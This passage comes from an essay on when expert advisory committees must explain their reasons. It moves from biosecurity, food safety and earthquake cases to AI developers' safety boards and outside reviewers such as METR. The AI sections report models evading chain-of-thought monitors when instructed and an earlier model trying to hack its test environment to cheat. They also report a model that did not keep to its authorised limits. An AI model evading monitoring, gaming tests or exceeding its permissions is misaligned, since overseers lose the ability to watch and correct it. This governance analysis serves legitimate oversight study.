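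Unlike the vote count, the board's published reasons showed the Health Secretary, who accepted its advice on 20 April, that members disagreed about what the virus could do as well as about how much risk to accept. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) acknowledged that such assessments ultimately depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

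The journals had agreed to consider leaving out the details only if trusted researchers could still get them, and at the March meeting officials told the board that they had not yet found a secure way to arrange this. In its findings, the board called urgently for such a system but did not say whether the lack of one had affected the vote. That omission is harder to excuse than the board's understandable decision not to reveal publicly what the security officials had told it. Some members may have supported full publication partly because the alternative was not workable, and the board could have said so without disclosing anything that would help someone make a virus.

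Some reasons carry a small risk of their own. The dissenters explained that Kawaoka's paper was less open to misuse because his team had worked with less virulent strains. A would-be attacker could use that comparison to choose which paper to read. This hardly mattered once the board had recommended publishing both. If one paper had stayed secret, the comparison would have belonged in a confidential version of the board's reasons.

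In its later report, the board pointed out that researchers can change the content, timing or distribution of dangerous findings, for example by delaying publication until a vaccine is widely available. A committee can likewise edit its reasons, delay their release or limit who receives them.

### Candour and privilege

Experts may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read what they say. At the Federal Reserve, newer members became more cautious in policy discussions even though the transcripts would stay private for five years, so delaying publication does not fully solve the problem.

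American law protects candour through the deliberative process privilege, which lets federal agencies withhold drafts and internal advice prepared before a decision. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v Sierra Club* (2021), an environmental group requested draft opinions in which government biologists had concluded that a proposed EPA rule was likely to jeopardise protected species. The biologists' superiors had not adopted the drafts, EPA then revised its proposal, and the final opinion found that the revised rule was unlikely to jeopardise the species. The Supreme Court held that the agencies could withhold the drafts.

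In *NLRB v Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the deliberative process privilege covers advice that officials receive before they decide, but not documents that explain what they have decided. If an agency expressly adopts an adviser's memo as its own reasons, the memo loses this protection. The privilege therefore gives little support to people who oppose a duty to give reasons. It allows experts to argue in private and change their minds, and a committee can do both before it agrees on a statement of reasons.

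### Should readers know who said what?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) drafted guidance on the scientific studies that pesticide companies should include when they apply to sell a product. Two campaign groups, ClientEarth and PAN Europe, asked for the drafts and the outside experts' comments on them. EFSA released the documents but masked the names beside the comments. The experts' names were already on EFSA's website, so the groups lacked only the information about which expert had made each comment.

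The EU's General Court sided with EFSA in 2013, but the groups won on appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015). The Court of Justice agreed with EFSA that the experts' names were personal data. Under the EU's data-protection rules at the time, the groups could have the names only if they showed a need for them and there was no reason to think that disclosure might harm the experts' legitimate interests. The court accepted that the groups needed the names to check each expert's impartiality. EFSA had argued that disclosure could harm the experts, but the court found this too general because EFSA had offered no specific evidence.

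EFSA then handed over the outside experts' names with their comments, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments* (2015). EFSA still withheld the names of its own staff and identified representatives of national governments only by country. Under the judgment, anyone who wants to know who said what on a committee has to show a need, and the committee could still resist if it had evidence of threats against a particular member.

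### The L'Aquila prosecutions

Italian prosecutors posed another kind of threat. In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, and a local amateur alarmed residents further by claiming he could predict earthquakes. On 31 March a commission of experts met to assess the evidence and advise the government. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists at the meeting raised the possibility of a major earthquake but did not claim to be certain. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil-protection official, gave the public a much more reassuring message. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

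In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote that he blamed them for failing to analyse the danger properly, not for failing to predict the L'Aquila earthquake. *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (Mackinnon, 2014) reported that appeal judges had cleared the six scientists. In November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed their acquittal (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

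The acquittals are only partly reassuring, because the scientists spent about five years under investigation or on trial. Another expert might decide it is safest to write nothing, or to warn of disaster after every tremor. Billi had also criticised the quality of the scientists' analysis, which is what a written statement of reasons makes visible.

But silence did not protect these scientists. They were cautious in the meeting, and the public heard an official's version of their advice. If they had published a page of their own saying that nobody could rule out a major earthquake, residents would have been better informed and the scientists would have had a better defence. Experts who advise honestly may well need legal protection from prosecution, but keeping their reasons secret is a poor substitute.

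### Time and boilerplate

The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2005) estimates how much time data monitoring committees spend on paperwork. It assumes 370 trials a year with two reports each and allows just under 759 hours for all the reporting, or about an hour per report. It also allows about two hours per trial for keeping records of meetings. The agency based these estimates on its experience with similar requirements and did not time any committees. These estimates may be too low. One commenter on an earlier version wanted the four hours allowed for writing a committee's procedures raised to twelve.

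An hour is plausible for a report that may consist of one sentence, but it is little guide to how long a full statement of reasons takes. The Kearl panel produced its addendum in less than four weeks and may have spent only a few days of that time writing. Imperial lost more time than that because the original report left out the reasons.

A committee that expects litigation may also write defensively. It may list every document it received, say that it "carefully considered" them all, and qualify each finding until nobody can prove it wrong. *Artegodan* arguably encourages this more than *Wingfoot* does, because it requires committees to answer contrary reports.

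A decision-maker can spot boilerplate by asking whether the same paragraph would fit a different case. "The committee considered all the evidence and found that the benefits outweigh the risks" would fit any drug that a committee has recommended, and an official can send it back without specialist knowledge. But when a data monitoring committee recommends continuing a trial, its report should use wording that would fit any trial, because more specific reasons could reveal interim results.

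### Four separate choices

Whoever sets up a committee has to decide whether it writes down its reasons, who receives them, when the public sees them and whether the reasons name individual members. An objection to one of these often does not apply to the others.

| Objection | Should the committee write its reasons? | Who should have the full version first? | When should the public see it? | Should it name members? |
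|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons would reveal interim trial results | Yes | The committee and its statistician | After the trial | The objection does not affect this |
| Reasons would spread dangerous knowledge | Yes | Officials cleared to read it | A summary at once, and the rest when it is safe | The objection does not affect this |
| Publicity would inhibit or endanger members | Yes | The decision-maker | With the decision | Only if members agree or someone shows a need |
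| Reasons take time and turn into boilerplate | Yes for major conclusions, perhaps not for routine ones | The decision-maker | With the decision | The objection does not affect this |

Only the objection about time counts directly against writing reasons at all, and it is weak when a committee reaches a few important conclusions a year. Mr Justice Sedley's point that experts cannot put some judgements into words counts against it less directly, and members can at least record that they relied on such a judgement. If experts give advice only orally, they and the official must both rely on the official's memory of it, though a determined defender of candour might still think this safest because any document can leak or end up in court.

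If a committee writes down its reasons when it reaches its conclusion, the record is useful even if nobody reads it for years. Unlike the Kearl panel, a data monitoring committee can prove that its stated reasons are the original ones, because the minutes of its closed sessions were written before anyone knew the trial's result.

When part of the reasoning has to stay secret, a committee can write a full confidential statement and publish a summary. The summary may be more comforting than the original, as De Bernardinis's message was. The committee should write the summary itself, or at least approve it, and state what kind of information it has left out and why. Someone outside the committee should be able to read both versions and say publicly if they don't match.

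The committee also needs to decide in advance when to publish the reasons it withholds. A trial has an obvious end date, but research on a dangerous virus does not, so somebody has to review the secrecy every year or two. That person should not benefit from it. A drug company would rather not publish its committee's doubts, and an AI developer that redacts an outside reviewer's report may have a similar motive as well as a real security concern.

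## What do AI developers' safety boards explain when a model is released?

OpenAI's internal safety board, the Safety Advisory Group, works much like the advisory committees described so far. It studies the evidence on a new AI model and recommends whether to release it, and the company's leadership decides. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026, it published a long technical report and two shorter explanations. These describe the company's view of the model's safety in detail but give much less information about what the group advised and why.

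### OpenAI's advisers and the people they answer to

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in its first safety framework, drafted in 2023, to help its leaders and board prepare for safety decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the group works now. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

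OpenAI staff test each new model and send the company's safety group a report on its capabilities. If those capabilities have reached a threshold, the group also receives a report on safeguards. That report describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It must give OpenAI's leadership the reasons for its recommendation, and the company commits to documenting the group's "decision and reasoning".

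OpenAI has therefore imposed something close to a duty to give reasons on its advisers, covering approvals as well as refusals. But those reasons are not shared widely. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI promises the public "our reasoning for the deployment decision", which is the company's reasoning rather than the group's. The framework does not require the leadership to explain why it has rejected the group's advice, whereas the European Commission must give reasons when it departs from the advice of its medicines committee.

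The group is also less independent than most of the committees in the court cases. The leadership appoints its members and chair for renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so when members disagree, the recorded reasoning may be mainly the chair's. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice.

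A second body, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has more power. It is a committee of directors that the company made into an independent oversight body in 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had been reviewing the plan, that the committee would stay with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It also promised that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

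| Body | Power over a release | Reasons required by the 2025 framework | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Yes, a rationale and a record of its reasoning | Leadership |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) | Decides | Yes, the company's reasoning for the decision | The public, with redactions |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews, and under the 2025 commitments can halt | None specified | Nobody specified |

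The last row matters because a committee that can stop a release approves it by staying silent. If Kolter's committee examines a model and lets the release go ahead, the framework does not require the committee to record why it was satisfied. The second doctor in *Wooder*, who had a similar power, had to give reasons.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's new law on advanced AI models and the European Union's code of practice for them. In it, OpenAI says it documents a justification for accepting a model's risks, taking account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". Like the heart-drug committee's prediction about liver damage, this lets people know in advance what should make them reconsider.

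Outsiders may not see these conditions. OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments, but it does not specifically promise in the framework to publish the justification itself. If it makes a material change to the framework, however, it must publish its justification for the change within 30 days.

### The reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, and said it would release the model anyway with stronger protections. The release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers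 were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

OpenAI's reasons for the Critical rating are fairly easy to follow. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes an experiment in which staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in. Experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a second experiment, Astra gained control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

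The card also contains evidence that suggests Astra may not meet the Critical threshold, which is about hardened systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 problems in one set, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI does not explain how this result fits with its own experiments. Perhaps the two companies used different definitions or gave Astra different amounts of time. Under *Artegodan*, a committee would probably have had to explain such a difference. Here the omission did little harm, because OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

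The biological findings are a better example of how to give reasons. To find out whether Astra could help an expert create a new biological weapon, OpenAI ran four tests of skills that such work might need, and set a provisional threshold for each with advice from outside experts. Astra reached none of the thresholds. Its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 in a test that involved predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter. It came closer in a test on packaging viruses used in gene therapy, with 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology. A biologist who disagrees can challenge specific parts of this reasoning, for example by arguing that the thresholds are too high or that the tests measure the wrong skills.

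### Why were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI's reasoning from its evidence on safeguards to its conclusion is harder to follow. *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies the danger that malicious people might use the model for cyberattacks and the danger that the model might attack something on its own initiative. On the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. On the second, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding computer systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

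These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. They don't show that the remaining risk is low enough, because Astra is also far more capable, so each harmful request that gets through could do more damage. OpenAI also uses separate programs that check what the model writes and can block it, and it can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It hired four outside organisations to look for ways round the safeguards, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. The company's own searches did find new tricks that got the model to give some help with attacks, and it took measures against them.

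The public documents don't state how much risk remains after all these protections or why that amount is acceptable. The Kearl panel's first report had a similar gap on greenhouse gases. OpenAI's advisers presumably had more to go on, since the internal report on safeguards has to assess the remaining risk. The published summary describes the protections individually but gives no overall assessment.

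The hardest judgement concerned monitoring. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses automatic monitors to check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

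That reply is reasonable, but one protection had weakened while another had strengthened, and somebody had to decide whether the trade-off was acceptable. Two members of the Safety Advisory Group could have supported the release for incompatible reasons, like members A and B of the imaginary panel. One might have trusted Astra's good behaviour and thought the monitors hardly mattered. The other might have doubted the behaviour tests but expected the monitors to catch most problems in ordinary use. If researchers then showed that Astra behaves well only when it suspects a test, the first member would have to reconsider, but the second might not.

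OpenAI also didn't explain how its actions fit its own rule on halting development. The 2025 framework said that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after its AI agents compromised another company's systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The company may have regarded the new controls as the standards its framework called for, or it may have changed the rule, but *Path to Astra* doesn't mention the rule. The Safety Advisory Group oversees compliance with the framework, so its view on this point would have been particularly useful.

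### Is a system card a statement of reasons?

The Astra system card gives an unusually direct answer to this question. OpenAI describes the part on safeguards as "a public summary" of an internal report that informed both the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. That part therefore condenses the evidence the group considered before giving its advice, as a summary of the trial data would for the heart-drug committee.

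Elsewhere, the card gives the company's reasons for finding Astra Critical for cyberattacks but not for biology. Its reasons on biology would satisfy the *Artegodan* test. The card cannot satisfy *Wingfoot*, because a company writing for the public may choose the most persuasive arguments from a long internal discussion. Readers of the summary learn that the group made a recommendation, but not whether it attached conditions or whether anyone disagreed.

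A system card can also change. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's section on the limits of its behavioural tests of Astra. It wrote in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is sensible, and OpenAI deserves credit for dating and describing its revisions. But outsiders cannot tell how much weight the group gave this limitation when it made its recommendation. A dated record of the group's reasons, like a data monitoring committee's closed minutes, would show this.

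Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, states which of the company's thresholds the model reached. Threshold findings are conclusions about what a model can do, so a reader can accept all of them and still disagree with the release. To explain a release, a developer also has to say why its safeguards are good enough for a model with those abilities, and who judged them to be.

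### Approvals are explained better than delays

American ethics boards must explain their rejections but not their approvals. OpenAI did roughly the opposite. It supported Astra's release with dozens of test results but wrote much less about the decision in August to hold back some of the work. In announcing that decision, OpenAI said that evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments had led it to its conclusion "last night". It gave no scores, did not identify the experts, and did not say which activities it was pausing.

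OpenAI had good excuses for this. It was acting quickly, caution takes less evidence to justify than a release does, and it published fuller results within a month. A later delay is harder to excuse. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This explains what was wrong with the model, but outsiders still cannot tell who stopped the release. The Safety Advisory Group might have recommended against it, the leadership might have acted first, or the directors' committee might have used its power to halt it.

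The difference from ethics boards probably comes from who wants the explanation. When a developer refuses to release its own model, the applicant and the decision-maker are the same company, so nobody outside has much claim to an explanation. But when it releases a model, it needs the confidence of customers and governments.

Delaying a release without explanation still leaves other developers unaware of the fault, and they may be about to release models that share it. It also doesn't commit the advisers to applying the same standard in later cases, as Schauer said giving reasons does. If OpenAI's advisers published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, outsiders could check whether the next model met it. If the standard stays inside the company, the leadership can relax it without outsiders noticing.

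### What other developers have required

Other large developers have also left the final decision to senior managers, but have required different written material. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. They also had to share the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback from internal and external experts.

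Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The older rule is still useful to study because directors received the underlying documents before a release, whereas in a briefing they see only what the company's leaders choose to present. A director who has the experts' comments can ask why the chief executive disagreed with one of them.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 came closer to requiring advisers to give reasons. Staff had to send the executives responsible for AI governance a recommendation arguing that the safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and that Microsoft could deploy it securely. Executives who disagreed could see which point they were rejecting. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk is partly a value judgement, so the D.C. Circuit's distinction between scientific and policy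 advice would apply to it.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed the general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Reviewers at both companies could therefore prevent a release, so their reasons for approving one matter more than those of a purely advisory group.

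Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version that the board had not reviewed beforehand. If the board had published a short, dated approval for each model it reviewed, anyone could have noticed at the time that this one was missing.

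### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board explains its conclusions much more fully, although it has no role in releasing AI models. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta set up the board with funding from a separate trust, and its members are not Meta employees. A panel of members decides each case and publishes its decision with reasons. Members who disagree can have their view included, usually without their names. Meta has to carry out the decision on the post. It may reject the board's wider recommendations, but it has to respond to them publicly.

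In its best-known case, Facebook's Oversight Board reviewed the company's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump's account in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May the board upheld the suspension but criticised its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty and justify it. The decision also recorded that Facebook had declined to answer some of the board's questions, so readers knew where the board's information was incomplete. A developer's own system card is unlikely to list questions the developer refused to answer for its safety board.

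The comparison has limits. The Oversight Board usually reviews posts that the public has already seen, after Meta has acted, and can take weeks over a case. A safety board reviews a secret product before its release, and its evidence may include working attack methods. Its members are also employees, who may be less free to criticise the company in public than a retired judge or a professor. But the Oversight Board shows that a technology company can tolerate published criticism, including dissenting views, from a body it created, and can be required to respond.

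### The case for keeping deliberations internal

Developers' strongest argument for secrecy is that their safety boards consider information that could help attackers. The flaws that Astra found in the browser and the operating system may still be unfixed, so OpenAI withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks. It also shares its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outside experts. Few people would want the Safety Advisory Group to publish which pathogen worries it most. The framework also allows OpenAI to redact or summarise disclosures to protect intellectual property, which is a legitimate reason but easier to abuse.

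Developers could also argue that publishing reasons would discourage candour. If an employee writes that a model is unsafe and the leadership overrules her, a claimant's lawyers could use that document after an accident. If her objection were going to be published, she might soften it, as the newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee softened theirs. The leadership might also start appointing people who rarely object, and could do so quickly because it chooses the group's members every year. Publication could also slow decisions. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night in August and announced it the next day, which it might not have done if the group had first had to agree on a text for publication.

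These arguments justify keeping the discussion private and editing the reasons, but they are much less convincing as grounds for withholding the group's conclusion, its main reasons, and whether any members disagreed. The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers dealt with information at least as dangerous and still published the arguments of both its majority and its dissenters.

OpenAI's rules also weaken the argument from security. Its employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation with the most sensitive information left out, so the company has accepted that it can separate the advice from the dangerous details. Parts of that summary might still be unsuitable for publication, since employees, unlike the public, have a duty of confidence. But OpenAI would only have to edit an existing summary and add the group's reasons, which its framework already requires it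 to record.

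## What must outside reviewers of AI models explain?

OpenAI can replace the members of its Safety Advisory Group every year, so outsiders would have some grounds to doubt the group's approval of a model even if they could read the group's reasons. Developers also ask independent organisations to examine their models. These reviewers have to explain different things depending on what they provide.

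Some reviewers provide only a test result, such as Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 problems in one set. These reviewers need to describe their method but do not need to say whether the model is safe. Others give an opinion on whether the developer's evidence supports its claim that a risk is low. A sign-off would go further and state that the release may go ahead.

METR is a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help. The 2026 publications listed on its website include pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The list also includes four reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, following a first review in October 2025.

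These reviews are advisory. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company reports on risk every three to six months, not with each release, and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so the public may have been using a model for months before the reviewers comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before its directors review the report, but the reviewer still could not stop a release.

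### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that AI that can do AI research without people could improve so quickly that every other danger from AI would arrive sooner. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's argument, the evidence on each side and the points of disagreement.

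Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because the model could not easily do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, which implies that a model would automate AI research before, for example, weapons research. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the tests of independent work for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

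The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, each would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that the answers were compatible with any risk from zero to 50 per cent.

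Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the employees who gave reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic's report counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.

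The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

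Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could speed up progress enough to cause the harm Anthropic feared. METR also thought the "early proxy" claim was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it.

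### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but explained that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 had persuaded it, along with the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field in the months since its release. Some private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped.

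If METR had issued only its conclusion, readers would have taken its agreement with Anthropic as an independent expert endorsement of Anthropic's report, which METR thought inadequate. From METR's written reasons, readers can also learn what would undermine that agreement. If someone showed that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of biology, METR would lose one of its main grounds for agreeing, regardless of what the 16 employees had said.

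The review would satisfy both court tests fairly easily. It links findings to conclusions, as *Artegodan* requires, and identifies the evidence that persuaded the reviewers, as *Wingfoot* requires. But the best evidence, months of uneventful public use, did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement does little to show that the release was justified at the time. The same kind of evidence will also be missing when Anthropic releases its next model.

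METR's ratings could also mislead someone who reads only the table. METR called a flaw "significant" if it introduced real uncertainty but did not affect the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion. It found several significant flaws and no critical ones. But these ratings depend partly on outside evidence that Anthropic's argument did not use. METR acknowledged that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical.

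METR explained its disagreements much more fully than its agreements. Anthropic had claimed that the risk would remain very low across the whole industry if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. METR rated the reasoning "sufficient" and marked its own view as "agree", but gave no argument. Low risk at one company does not obviously imply low risk across the industry, since more developers mean more chances for someone's precautions to fail.

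### Who controlled the text?

Anthropic and METR had a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general veto over publication. METR disclosed the veto and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

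Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so vetoing publication would have been embarrassing because people would have asked where the review was. This offers some protection, but a reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished text on 27 April. Such exchanges are useful for correcting mistakes, and nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic misused them.

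The public version of Anthropic's own February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic had not asked METR to assess any redactions in the section on automated research, but that section relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including the full survey. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR had more information in two earlier reviews, both about the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise act against people's wishes. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, METR again read the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version. A reviewer who has read both versions can at least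 tell the public whether the missing parts matter.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the *Frontier Risk Report*, according to an announcement reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The sentence about redactions is valuable because it covers evidence that readers would not otherwise know was missing.

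### What Anthropic did in reply

METR published two versions of its review of the February report. The original assessed the report as Anthropic had written it. In the updated version, METR dropped one significant and one minor objection because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the crucial question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. METR (2026) still advised readers to use the original, which is the better record of what Anthropic got wrong on its own.

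These corrections did not resolve METR's main objections. The policy does not require Anthropic to answer a reviewer's objections, or to explain why it still relies on an argument that the reviewer found inadequate. The European Commission must give its reasons when it departs from its medicines committee's advice. A similar duty would suit Anthropic's case well, because Anthropic and METR agreed on the conclusion and differed only about the reasons for it.

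A reviewer can also miss a risk that the developer has not thought of. Contractors had been rating the answers of Anthropic's models on platforms where filters against biological weapons were switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of chats at 133 million. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the missing filters had increased the danger in practice, but admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its favourable opinion on automated research gave no assurance about them.

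### When must Anthropic have a review?

Anthropic's policy has detailed rules for outside reviews but seldom requires one. A review is compulsory if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI systems has dramatically accelerated progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the London research institute GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Anthropic's leaders, directors and trustees decide whether a report meets that definition.

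A highly capable model could therefore go without compulsory outside review if its report had few redactions. This rule makes sense if reviews are meant to make up for what the public cannot read, but less sense if they are meant to have an expert check the argument, since most readers could not have found the survey's flaws even if they had seen the questions.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thought it should request one next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, in October and November. Anthropic deserves credit for arranging reviews before its own rules required them, but a company can stop reviews that are voluntary.

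When a formal review takes place, Anthropic promises to ask the reviewer for a public written report. The reviewer must address whether the risk report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and must suggest ways to reduce the risks. If the reviewer disagrees with a key claim, it must explain why. It must also say whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they bear on any of its disagreements. Apart from confidential information, the reviewer may publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it.

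This comes close to a duty to give reasons, and a certificate without an explanation would not satisfy it. A reviewer that agrees has less to explain. It must still assess the reasoning, but one word such as "sufficient" might be enough, judging by METR's rating of the industry-wide claim.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

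The promise did not settle what the evaluators could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over this, fearing that reviewers would reveal trade secrets. METR responded by proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. A person familiar with the talks said the company had become more open as they went on.

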